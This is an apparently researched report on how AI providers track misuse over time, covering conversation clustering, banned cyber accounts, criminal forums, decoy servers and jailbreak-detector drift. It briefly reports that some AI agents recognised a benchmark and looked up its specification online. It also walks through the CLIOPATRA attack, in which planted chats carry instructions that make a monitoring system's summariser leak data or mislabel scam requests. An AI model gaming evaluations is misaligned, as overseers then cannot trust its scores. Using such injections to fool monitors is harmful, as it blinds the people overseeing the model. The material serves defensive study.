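Clio is now called Anthropic Insights, and outside researchers have begun to use it. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), three teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The teams saw only the groups the conversations were sorted into and the size of each group, not the conversations themselves.

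None of the three studies was about misuse, but some of the groups described it. Anthropic passed these to its safeguards team and shared most of them with the researchers. It withheld those that described how users had got around its safeguards, so outsiders who build a threat model from this data will learn more about what attackers want than about how they get past safeguards. Anthropic redacted or removed less than 5% of the groups it reviewed in each study, excluding one Oxford question whose results it dropped because it suspected that faulty wording had made them misleading.

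Anthropic's guidance for these researchers, *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), gives reasons to read the 2024 accuracy figures with caution. It warns that group descriptions tend to overstate harm, because the prompts instruct the model to prefer names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. A group can therefore sound worse than its typical member. If a question requires the model to find a problem in every conversation, the model will report one even where none exists. The accuracy tests covered only what people talked about, and Anthropic says nobody should cite them to support judgements about a user's emotions or the model's behaviour.

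Group sizes are also a poor measure of drift. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, and a change in how the model phrases its summaries can split one topic into several. If a group called "write bank impersonation scripts" grows from 300 to 600 conversations, the second run may have merged two groups that the first kept apart. Anthropic recommends using classifiers with fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clustering to see what each category contains. To update a threat model this way, a provider would find the new method by clustering, define it, and then run the same classifier on the old and new logs.

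*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) compares Clio with similar systems at other companies. Microsoft's system for studying health conversations also summarises them, groups them and names the groups. OpenAI's system removes personal details and then applies five classifiers with up to 333 fixed labels each. OpenAI publishes only results that combine at least 100 users. Google's ATLAS, which maps how people use its Gemini models in the economy, also assigns conversations to categories. All three were built to study ordinary use. Fixed labels make it easier to compare one month with the next, but they hide a new kind of fraud under the closest existing label.

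The main publications on misuse itself are collections of cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from fraud to surveillance. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they aren't typical. The cases also don't all come from its logs. Its *Threat Intelligence* page lists detection tools, its enforcement team, outside intelligence partners and public sources as starting points. Anthropic used both automated safeguards and investigations to find the 832 accounts in its study of banned cyber attackers. These cases can add routes and tools to a threat model, but a rise in their number may only mean that partners sent more tips.

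### Reading agent sessions

In most of the cyber operations Anthropic described in September 2026, the AI itself carried out or coordinated parts of the attack. Such an attack leaves a long record of commands and results, which is harder to summarise than a chat.

Clio's cost estimate assumed 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per conversation. At the same 2024 prices, having the small model read 100,000 agent sessions of 100,000 tokens each would cost about $2,500 instead of $45. That is still affordable, and prices have fallen since. The bigger difficulty is fitting hours of work into a two-sentence summary. When Tamkin and colleagues checked 200 summaries by hand, the main fault was that summaries of long conversations on several topics left out some of the user's requests. The model usually kept the most harmful requests, but the harmful step in an agent session may be one unremarkable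 command among hundreds. A provider could summarise each stage of a session separately and then check the stages together.

METR's study is the main outside analysis of agent sessions so far. It uses conversations from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate how much time the agent saves programmers. It shows that outsiders can study such sessions, but it doesn't show how well anyone can find misuse in them.

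### CLIOPATRA

Publishing group descriptions is safe only if they don't reveal what a particular person said. Annamalai and colleagues tested this by attacking their own copy of Clio. Their attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and tries to learn which illness that person has mentioned to a chatbot.

The attacker writes a chat with the same age, gender and symptom as the victim's, so that Clio is likely to group the two together. The chat also contains an instruction that makes Clio's summarising model copy the attacker's text, and another for the model that describes the group to include any medical history. If Clio drops groups with fewer than 50 chats, the attacker submits 49 copies. The victim's chat brings the group to 50, and Clio publishes a description of it.

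The researchers tried this on 100 synthetic medical chats, each mixed with 1,000 real chats from WildChat, a public collection. A model that guessed the illness from the age, gender and symptom alone was right 22% of the time. When Claude models ran the copy of Clio, the best version of the attack was right 39% of the time, including lucky guesses. A more cautious attacker, who answered only when a description named an illness, gave an answer for 17% of the victims and was always right. The study's headline figure of up to 65% comes from the same cautious attack on Qwen models, for which nobody had adapted Clio's prompts. With 100,000 chats instead of 1,000, the figure for Claude fell to 2%, even though the attacker knew five symptoms instead of one.

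Clio's last defence against privacy leaks, an auditing model, failed in tests across four families of models. The researchers gave it 163 descriptions that had revealed a victim's illness, and it marked none as a privacy violation. More than half got the top score for privacy, because an age, a gender and a common illness look generic to someone who isn't searching for a particular person.

When the researchers reported the attack, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, commented on the attack's feasibility, and described fixes it was exploring. In its August 2026 appendix, Anthropic called planted conversations possible but impractical, because the attacker wouldn't know a study's dates or questions in advance and the copies would have to survive random sampling and human review. Anthropic also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the published groups,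 and the team identified none. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the Imperial audit didn't consider planted conversations, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances could know a study's design beforehand.

They are right about the audit, but random sampling is a serious obstacle to the attack. If Anthropic sampled 250,000 of the 25 million conversations from the period a study covers, the attacker would have to plant about 4,900 copies to get 49 into the sample, and the victim's own conversation would still have only a 1% chance of being included. The attack is therefore a poor way to learn about one chosen person. It is more useful as a reason to distrust the auditing model, which failed even though it faced none of these obstacles.

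Differential privacy offers firmer protection by adding random noise, which limits how much any one conversation can affect the output. In the researchers' test of URANIA, a system that works this way, the cautious attacker's answers were right 48% of the time with Claude models, down from 100%, even at a weak privacy setting. The cost is detail, since URANIA covers fewer topics than Clio. (Kairouz helped to develop URANIA as well as the attack.)

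CLIOPATRA also matters for detecting misuse, because the planted chats controlled what the summarising model wrote. A fraudster might use the same trick to get a request for a scam script summarised as a request for a birthday poem, and Clio would then group it with requests for poems. The study didn't test this, but a provider can by planting such chats in its own logs and checking which groups they end up in.

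### Misuse that the logs don't reveal

Clustering is least useful for rare, grave acts. Suppose one person asks for help with a weapon, and the provider samples 1% of its conversations. If the request is sampled and lands in a group of 1,000, it has a 5% chance of being among the 50 summaries that the describing model reads. The overall chance that the model reads it is one in 2,000, and even then the description would probably be about the other 999 conversations. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. For such harms, a provider needs a classifier that checks every conversation.

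The text of a request often doesn't show the user's intent. A request for a script of a phone call in which a grandson begs his grandmother for bail money could come from a fraudster, a playwright or a bank that trains its staff to spot fraud. Other activity on the account may help to tell them apart, but a careful fraudster will claim to have a legitimate purpose.

The logs also end when the user copies the text and leaves, so they can't show whether anyone made the call or lost money. Investigators sometimes search public sources for further evidence. For OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), they found online activity consistent with some of the tactics one user had described. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), attackers usually combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and some use several companies' models, so one provider may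 see only a small part of an operation.

Some customers are missing from these samples. Anthropic's safety runs of Clio included some traffic from businesses that connect their own software to Claude, but left out certain accounts, such as trusted organisations with a zero-retention agreement, under which Anthropic doesn't keep their conversations. The 2026 studies excluded business customers, and METR's sample included only people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Someone planning a fraud is probably less likely to agree to that. A threat model should record any misuse rate from these samples as applying only to the customers sampled.

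A stolen account can also lead a provider to attribute misuse to the wrong user. One group of criminals in Anthropic's September 2026 report used a company's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Their requests would have appeared in the logs under the name of a legitimate customer.

Attackers can also divide the work between accounts. Clio caught networks whose accounts all made similar requests. But if one account asks for a list of care homes, a second for a friendly phone script and a third for a translation, the requests will land in three different groups, each full of harmless conversations. To connect the accounts, investigators need other evidence, such as a shared payment card or the same text appearing in two accounts.

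The same problem can arise between two services of one company. *BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025) describes how privacy rules at a company like Microsoft can stop its business assistant from sharing users' prompts with its consumer chatbot. An attack that one team discovers today may therefore have gone unnoticed in the other service for months. The paper focuses on prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text that a model reads.

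Their remedy is a fingerprint that the services can share instead of the prompt. A program removes personal details, turns the remaining text into a list of numbers, and keeps only whether each number is positive, as a 1 or a 0. It then flips some of these digits at random, keeping each one with probability

$$p = \frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+1}$$

A smaller $\alpha$ gives more privacy but less accurate matching. At $\alpha = 2$, about 12% of a fingerprint's digits flip, which makes the original prompt harder to reconstruct but still gives similar prompts similar fingerprints. In tests, the method scored 0.94 on a measure that combines missed and false matches, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 for an older fingerprinting method. But a service creates a fingerprint only after its own defences have flagged a prompt as suspicious, so an attack that none of the services recognises will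 not be fingerprinted.

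## Following changes in who the attackers are

A threat model describes attackers' skill, resources and motives, but usage logs only record their requests. Investigators have to infer the rest from what an account did and from traces of the same person outside the service. Anthropic has published results from this kind of work on 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse.

### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

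*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It includes only the accounts with enough detail to show which techniques the user had tried.

The team summarised each account's activity and matched the techniques in the summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of cyberattack methods. The catalogue sorts techniques under 14 tactics, which are the aims of each part of an attack, such as getting into a network, avoiding detection or stealing data. The team recorded 13,873 observations from the accounts, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

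Most of these people used Claude to prepare for attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 574 (69%) used it to build tools, mostly malware, and 65% used it to hide files or code from defenders. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from one computer to another inside a network they had broken into.

Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three components: how threatening the person seems, how much the model contributed to the harm they asked for, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack fails if any of them is missing. But multiplying would give zero to some cases Anthropic wanted to catch. For example, a curious beginner with no bad intentions might experiment with a coding agent and end up with a working exploit that can spread by itself. Suppose this case gets 0 for threat, 0.9 for the model's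 contribution and 0.8 for potential impact (invented values on a scale from 0 to 1). The product is 0, but the sum is 1.7 out of a possible 3. Someone who deliberately builds working malware but has no known victim yet would also get zero under multiplication if impact counted as zero.

The disadvantage of adding is that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. An account can reach medium risk without harming anyone, so the share of accounts at medium risk or above is not the share that caused harm.

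Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score, at 0.28, and accounted for about 8% of the variation in the other components. The number of techniques was no better a guide, at 0.27. The highest-scoring actor, a suspected state-sponsored group whose espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, used 30 techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more. According to Guru and colleagues, the group differed from the others in how much of the operation it handed over to an AI agent. The 54 accounts that moved around inside networks also scored higher, averaging 56.4 compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

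These correlations describe only the attackers Anthropic caught. Highly skilled people who do serious harm and hide it well are missing from the data, and including them would probably strengthen the link between skill and risk. Still, the result is a reason to doubt the assumption, in any threat model, that a "novice" will do little damage.

The study also found that 80% of the accounts had misused the coding agent, Claude Code. The selection rule may have inflated this figure, because techniques are easier to identify in an agent's long record than in a short chat. An attacker who used only the chatbot was therefore probably less likely to qualify for the study.

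### Testing the rise from 33.5% to 56.1%

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second six months. This 22.6-point increase is very unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference would be 3.4 points if each half contained about 416 accounts. Guru and colleagues conclude that the attackers are moving towards riskier activities, but concede that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

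Odds make it possible to work out how much detection would have had to change to produce the whole rise. Call accounts at medium risk or above "riskier". The odds of seeing a riskier account in the study depend on how common such accounts really are and on how likely each kind is to be included:

$$\text{observed odds} = \text{true odds} \times \frac{\text{chance of including a riskier account}}{\text{chance of including a low-risk account}}$$

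The observed odds went from 0.335/0.665, or about 0.50, to 0.561/0.439, or about 1.28. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{0.561/0.439}{0.335/0.665} \approx 2.5$$

If the true mix of attackers stayed the same, riskier accounts' chance of being included in the study, relative to that of low-risk accounts, must have risen to about 2.5 times its earlier level. For example, suppose there were 1,000 riskier and 2,000 low-risk accounts in each half. In the first half, Anthropic catches and includes 20% of both kinds, so riskier accounts make up 200 of the 600 included, or 33%. In the second half, it catches and includes 50% of the riskier accounts and still 20% of the others, so riskier accounts make up 500 of 900, or 56%, even though the mix of attackers is the same.

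Such an improvement in six months would be large but possible, especially since investigators who have uncovered one major espionage campaign will probably look for others like it. A smaller improvement would explain part of the rise. If the preference for riskier accounts became 1.5 times as strong, the true share would have risen from 33.5% to about 46%.

Between the two halves of the study, requests for help with building tools fell by 12%, while attempts to find out which accounts exist on a victim's system rose by 8.9%. Attackers may really have moved from preparing attacks to carrying them out, but a detector that had become better at spotting live attacks would produce the same pattern. The median number of techniques per account is more informative. It stayed at 16, and it should have risen if investigators had begun to see more of what each account did.

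Scores could also have risen without any change in detection or the attackers, because AI models improved during the year and the model's contribution is one component of the score. The same person with the same plan could have scored higher in February 2026 than in April 2025 because Claude did more of the work. In a threat model, that change belongs under the tool rather than the attacker.

Anthropic could settle much of this with data it may still have. It could run one version of its detectors over the logs from both halves, or compare only accounts it found by a method that hadn't changed, such as tips from the same outside partners. Publishing the three components of the score separately would show whether the people or the model's contribution had changed. Monthly figures would also help, because a sudden jump when a new classifier launched would suggest better detection, while a gradual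 rise would better fit a change in behaviour. Until then, a maintainer can record that the accounts Anthropic catches have become riskier, and leave open how far this holds for attackers in general.

Anthropic has used the study's results to improve its detection of the highest-risk actors, so the share of risky accounts among those it bans may rise again in next year's study even if attackers stay the same.

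### Who appears in the reports of late 2026

AI companies also publish accounts of individual operations. In September 2026 Anthropic described misuse of Claude by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals after money, sellers of commercial spyware, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. A Russian-speaking actor that Anthropic links to state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, stole company data and demanded payment not to publish it. CyberScoop also reports that a group of Chinese undergraduates produced exploits. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, the cases have links to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen, and include accusations that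 Chinese AI companies copied Anthropic's models.

Anthropic's investigators conclude from these cases, as they did from the 832 accounts, that an attack's sophistication no longer shows who is behind it. A politically motivated hacker with stolen access keys, several criminals acting separately and a state espionage operator all ran campaigns against many victims. The cases prove that one person can now do this, but they aren't typical, so they can't show how many people do.

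OpenAI's report of 8 October 2026 covers covert political influence. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Russian operators ran a sham research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The local people who did its research apparently did not know who they were working for, so a threat model that counted everyone involved as an attacker would be wrong about most of the staff. An Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level.

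OpenAI had published two other cases in August. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes Russian accounts that promoted a think tank whose listed researchers said they had no connection with it. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* covers a fraud operation in Poipet, Cambodia, which used romance scams, fake investments and fake police calls. Finding two Russian-run research institutes in three months may not indicate a trend, because investigators who have just found one will recognise the next more easily.

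Google's reports are broader than the others because they cover both Gemini and other companies' tools. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers increasingly moving beyond simple prompts to systems in which several AI agents work on their own. The group's September report was already subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy". Anthropic's September report describes the same development. Because the two companies have different customers, their agreement is better evidence of a real change than either report alone, though it doesn't show what share of attackers work this way.

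None of these reports should be used to count attackers, partly because one attacker can use many accounts. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to a single campaign to copy its model, 18 times as many accounts as in Anthropic's whole study. Some banned attackers also return, so a count of bans would include them twice. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI described the return of an influence operation that probably came from Russia.

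### Forensics after an attack

After a break-in, forensic specialists examine the victim's system logs and any malware left behind to work out what happened. Because they start with the damage rather than with a user account, as investigators at an AI company do, they can find attackers who used a model that no company monitors.

Some cyberattacks leave unmistakable traces of AI. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay comparing sources of information on AI attacks, mentions malware that contacted a language model while running. It also describes how the security company Gambit Security got access to an attacker's private servers and found the instructions and project files the attacker had given to Claude Code. Such evidence can show what a person was trying to do and how much of the work they left to AI. Without it, investigators have to rely on indirect signs, such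 as commands that arrive faster than anyone could type them.

Forensic investigations cover only a small share of attacks. The essay cites a US Department of Justice finding that victims report about 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement. Many victims never pay for an investigation thorough enough to show whether AI was involved, and those who do often keep the results private. The number of AI-assisted attacks found also depends on how often investigators check for AI. If they check half of their cases instead of a tenth, they will find about five times as many, even if attackers have changed nothing. Checking every incident in a sample the same way would avoid this problem and begin to provide the measurement that the withdrawn ransomware figure lacked.

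According to the essay, forensics will probably become less informative over the next few years. Attackers can hide or fake the signs that investigators look for, and AI agents may get better at hiding their own traces. Evidence that depends on speed or writing style will probably stop being useful before evidence from seized servers does.

### What criminals write on forums

Forums show what some attackers want and what they think of AI tools, including tools that leave no trace in a provider's logs. In *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) analysed 163 discussions from January to July 2025 on 21 forums, ranging from beginners' sites to ones that admit members only by invitation or after vetting. The researchers selected the relevant discussions by hand from 12,707 threads returned by a security company's AI search tool.

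The researchers found more curiosity about AI than use of it. Participants argued over whether to bypass the safeguards of mainstream chatbots or buy AI products made for criminals, many of which seemed to be scams or thinly disguised versions of ordinary chatbots. They saw more promise in social engineering (manipulating people into handing over money or access) than in writing malware. The researchers rated the technical level of the discussions as low in 40%, medium in 28% and high in 32%, so the discussions were not confined to beginners.

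Dupont and colleagues acknowledge that their search tool may have missed threads that used unfamiliar jargon, that some of the participants are probably undercover analysts, and that criminals have good reasons to keep their most valuable knowledge to themselves. They also excluded threads about pornography and fake intimate images, so the study doesn't cover attackers who make those. By the end of 2026, the study's most important limitation is its age. All the discussions took place before the second half of Anthropic's study began, so the finding that criminals were only experimenting doesn't contradict a later rise.

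Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, cover a longer period. They searched a large archive of cybercrime forums for AI terms and found 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025. They sampled 3,203 of these for close reading and later added data up to 10 July 2026. They found that AI had caused little disruption. Most of its use was in schemes that already relied on automation, such as spam websites, social media bots and romance scams. Experienced programmers saved some time with AI, while beginners got more from ready-made scripts than from AI. From January 2026 many more forum members used Claude to write software, but mostly for ordinary programming tasks in their illegal businesses, and beginners complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it.

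This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that skill hardly predicts risk. Both can be true, because the two studies cover different people. A beginner who fails to get anything working may complain on a forum, but probably won't do enough to be among Anthropic's 832 accounts, so those accounts leave out most of the beginners for whom AI didn't work. Hughes and colleagues studied only forums that anyone can join, and a criminal with a profitable new method has little reason to explain it there. One could reasonably assume in a threat model that most novices still fail, and that the few who succeed can do as much harm as someone with training.

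Hughes and colleagues also show how an AI search tool can distort a sample. They used a language model to find threads about AI-assisted programming, and about 80% of its picks were relevant. But reading only those threads would have been misleading, because random samples showed that other uses of AI were far more common. Anyone who monitors forums with such a tool should also read some randomly chosen threads. The same caution applies to the study by Dupont and colleagues, whose threads all came from an AI search.

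A small share of users writes much of what appears on these sites. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) examined data up to January 2026 from nine fraud communities, with 50,761 users, on the dark web forum Dread. They assigned the communities to six stages of fraud, from acquiring technical tools to laundering the money. The 8.8% of users who were active in three or more stages wrote 48.4% of all posts and comments. If a few hundred of these users took up a new topic, interest would appear to surge across the whole site.

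They found much discussion of AI in communities where people exchange knowledge, and very little where they discuss deceiving banks or laundering money. This suggests AI had changed how fraudsters learn more than how they get paid. The posts are weaker evidence of what fraudsters do, since people who are good at laundering money may see no need to mention which software they use. The community that discusses banks is also small, with 1,476 posts compared with 31,133 in the main fraud community.

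Forums may become less useful as members move to private channels, since members know that police and security companies already read the forums. Prices could remain informative for longer than conversations, because sellers have to advertise. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what people charge for fake nude images. One seller offered them for a dollar each in 2023. If safeguards on mainstream tools make such images harder to produce, the price should rise.

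### Decoy servers

A decoy server, or honeypot, is a computer that looks like a worthwhile target but has no real users, so almost every attempt to access it is an attack. The operator knows how many decoys there are and how long they have been online. If 100 identical decoys record 300 attacks in one month and 600 in the next, the increase can't be due to victims becoming more willing to report attacks.

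Decoys can record attackers' activity regardless of which model they use, and without relying on a victim to notice an attack. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* proposes building decoys specifically to attract AI agents and learn about their goals and tactics. The author thinks these decoys could be a durable source of data, but gives no results from any. Researchers would need experiments to find out how reliably a decoy can distinguish an AI agent from an ordinary script, which can also work much faster than a person.

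Decoys mostly attract people who attack whatever they can find. The ShinyHunters affiliates, who searched widely for ways into companies, might have come across one. The Russian actor who wanted Ukrainian drone technology would be less likely to, unless the decoy imitated a drone manufacturer, and fraudsters who phone pensioners never would. Decoys can also become less useful as attackers learn to recognise them, so the operator has to replace some while keeping others unchanged for comparison. The number of attacks can also double without the number of attackers doubling, because one person can scan the same 100 servers again.

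### When a provider's count falls

Bans and strict safeguards change where attackers go as well as what they do. Some give up, while others move to an open-weight model on their own computer, where no provider can see them. The number of bans is the product of three things:

$$\text{bans} = \text{attackers} \times \text{share who use the service} \times \text{chance of catching each one}$$

Suppose 1,000 fraudsters use the voice-cloning company's service and it bans 40% of them, or 400, in a year. It then introduces strict identity checks. Of the 1,000, 300 give up, 300 switch to an open-weight voice model and 400 stay. The next year, the company bans 40% of those who stayed, or 160. Bans have fallen by 60%, but the number of active fraudsters has fallen by only 30%. If all 600 who left had given up, the company would still have banned 160.

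The safeguard may still have reduced the harm done by the fraudsters who moved. If the open-weight model's voices fool half as many people, the 300 fraudsters who use it do as much harm as 150 did before. Total harm then falls by 45%, less than the fall in bans suggests but more than the fall in the number of fraudsters.

The main reason to read a lower count as less misuse is that many of the schemes on the forums earn very little, so a small obstacle can make them unprofitable. Hughes and colleagues found that after 2024 forum members complained about how hard it was to find safeguard workarounds that lasted more than a week. They conclude that safeguards slow criminals down even when they are fairly easy to get past. In the discussions that Dupont and colleagues collected, some members also dismissed models run at home as far too slow and weak for serious work. These opinions date from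 2025, though, and each new open-weight model makes them less reliable.

The same discussions give some reason to read it as a loss of visibility. Members liked local models because these had fewer restrictions and nobody could monitor their use, and they warned each other that OpenAI and Anthropic work with the police. By October 2025, OpenAI was also increasingly seeing people use more than one model, which makes switching easier. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* lists three conditions, any one of which would probably lead attackers to leave monitored services: open-weight models give similar value for money, safeguards become too strict to work around, or most attacks no longer need the best models. An attacker can also make up for a weaker model by letting it run for longer.

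For example, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos. All the cyber operations in the report used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Anthropic points to safeguards that greatly reduce what Mythos will do for an attacker, and these may well have worked. But attackers who found those models too restrictive could have used Anthropic's other models or another developer's. In early June 2026, Anthropic was also still testing its most capable model before a wider release, so the public had access for at most the last part of the nine months that the report covers. The investigators may also have missed some attackers.

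Outside evidence could help to decide between the two readings:

| Evidence | If most attackers gave up | If most moved to open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Forensics | Fewer attacks with signs of AI | About as many, but fewer that lead back to the provider's models |
| Forums | Fewer people trying to use AI for crime | More questions about running models at home |
| Decoy servers | Fewer attacks by AI agents | Little or no fall |

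The forum evidence needs the most careful interpretation, because people also stop discussing a method once everyone knows how to use it. Hughes and colleagues found that discussion of automatically written articles for spam websites peaked early and then declined, which they think may reflect successful adoption.

Both readings are probably right about different attackers. Someone who wanted to make a few hundred dollars and has no suitable computer will often give up, whereas a funded group with specialists can set up its own model within days. A fall in bans would then suggest that fewer novices are attacking, but it would be almost no evidence about funded groups, which can do far more harm per attack. If a threat model has separate entries for the two, its maintainers can mark the frequency for funded groups as unknown and lower the frequency for novices, provided that forensics or decoys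 also show a fall.

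## Repeating red-team tests as attacks and attackers change

A company that can no longer see an attacker can still have red-team testers imitate one. The results depend on which attacks the testers tried, what kind of attacker they imitated and which model they attacked, and these go out of date at different rates. New ways to get around a safeguard can appear within days, while developers replace a model after some months. A new kind of attacker, such as an organised call centre, may appear at any time.

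If testers, attacks and model all change at once, nobody can tell which change affected the result. Suppose novices got 10% of last year's attacks past the voice-cloning company's old model, and specialists now get 30% of a new set past its new one. The new model may be weaker, the new attacks may be better, or the specialists may be more skilled. The company can first have novices run last year's attacks on the new model to see what effect the change of model had. The novices can then try the new attacks, and the specialists can run both sets.

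### How quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it would normally refuse. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how fast a jailbreak detector loses accuracy. Their dataset has about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month, left it unchanged and tested it on the next nine months. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

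They also tried self-labelling, which means retraining the detector every week on its own labels. People label only the first month of prompts. After that, the current detector labels each week's new prompts as jailbreaks or harmless, and the researchers add those labels, right or wrong, to the next version's training data. Over the whole period, this cut the false negative rate from about 4% to 0.3% at the same false positive rate. Retraining on labels from people did no better. On a service with 1,000 jailbreaks and a million harmless prompts, the retrained detector would miss about 3 jailbreaks instead of 40, with about 1,000 false alarms either way.

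Self-labelling works as long as new jailbreaks resemble earlier ones closely enough for the detector to recognise most of them. Each version then learns from slightly altered jailbreaks that the previous one caught. When an attack is wholly new, the detector labels its prompts harmless, and retraining passes the mistake to the next version. Piet and colleagues tested two attacks absent from their data, in which a program searches for text that defeats a model's refusals. The retrained detector caught only 10% of the prompts that had drawn a harmful answer in one attack and 14% in the other.

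The method also needs enough labelled prompts to start with. With only one week of human-labelled prompts and monthly retraining, the detector caught 95.6% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.3%, compared with 95.5% for a detector that was never retrained. Retraining only on the half of the prompts that the detector was least sure about, to reduce computation, also brought no benefit.

The researchers built a separate monitor for unfamiliar attacks that checks what a prompt does rather than what it looks like. It takes prompts that drew a harmful answer, separates the suspected jailbreak from the request, and combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests. It flags the prompt if the answers cover at least five different kinds of harm. The monitor caught 51% and 79% of the harmful prompts from the two automated attacks. But its false positive rate was 1%, ten times the detector's,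 so it is better suited to showing new attacks to analysts, who can then add them to the detector's training data, than to blocking users.

These figures come from a fairly easy case. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. Someone who keeps rewording a prompt until it gets through could change their methods much more abruptly. Piet and colleagues also left out jailbreaks spread over several messages and assumed that a prompt's correct label never changes, so their results don't cover new policies or new code words.

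About 3,000 of the jailbreak samples are also simulated. The researchers took 76 jailbreaks from a website where people voted on them, and drew ten samples for each day based on how many votes each jailbreak had or how fast it was gaining them. The measured pace of drift therefore depends partly on this model of how people choose jailbreaks. The study is good evidence that a detector can get noticeably worse within months, but another service shouldn't assume that its detector will miss 5.5% of jailbreaks after nine months.

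### Evidence since then

Nobody seems to have repeated the measurement on newer traffic with known dates. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (October 2026) still cites the 2023 data as its longitudinal evidence. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a system that detected the arrival of real jailbreaks in 17 of 20 trials. However, the researchers had inserted the jailbreaks at a known moment, and they say this does not test natural drift.

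The closest parallel comes from malware detection. Some malware generates web addresses by formula to contact its operators, and security companies train detectors to recognise those addresses. *DRIFT* (2026) tested such detectors on data from progressively later years. Their false negative rates rose sharply with the time since training, and even those trained on 2023 data got worse within a year or two, so yearly retraining helped only briefly. Malware authors have long had to deal with detectors, so these results may be a better guide to determined attackers than jailbreaks that people voted for on a website.

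*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor updates a detector already used in a product. The system measures how far each conversation is from its ten nearest neighbours in the training data and groups the most unusual ones. When a group reaches 30 conversations, staff decide whether it shows a new harm, a harmless change in what users ask about, or noise. Staff also collect new jailbreaks from customers, research papers and security forums. For each confirmed threat, AI models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, so that the detector doesn't learn to block a whole topic.

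Updating the detector took 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Over two months from April 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. That count comes from Sangfor, which employs several of the authors. The study also doesn't measure how many attacks went unnoticed, and fewer than 30 unusual requests from an attacker might never form a group large enough for review. Still, the study suggests that finding new attacks, rather than retraining, is now the slow part of keeping a detector current.

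Detectors also take longer to learn some new attacks than others. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) updated detectors during successive waves of unfamiliar attacks and found that the more complex attacks needed more updating before the detectors stopped them reliably.

The harmless prompts also need refreshing. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) points out that a threshold chosen on a curated set of harmless prompts may give a very different false positive rate on real conversations. If the rate is 1% instead of the intended 0.1%, staff get ten times as many false alarms. They might then loosen the threshold to reduce their workload, which would let more attacks through even without any change in the attackers' methods.

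### Why fixed test sets age

Engineers can retrain a detector, but the test they use to check it also goes out of date. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical benchmark from 2024 that asks AI agents to find flaws in real programs. By 2026, developers have patched most of the flaws and people have published explanations of them. An agent trained in 2026 scores higher because it has seen the solutions, and the test omits kinds of flaw that have since become common. Agents can also learn a test's format without seeing its questions, and some have recognised that they were taking a benchmark and searched online for its specification.

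An old test can overstate or understate risk, depending on what it measures. It makes an agent look better at hacking than it would be on new software, but it also makes a model's safeguards look stronger than they are, because the developer may have trained the model to refuse those very prompts. According to Abdelnabi and colleagues, security researchers kept testing intrusion detectors on data from the early 1990s for over a decade, although it was obsolete within two years.

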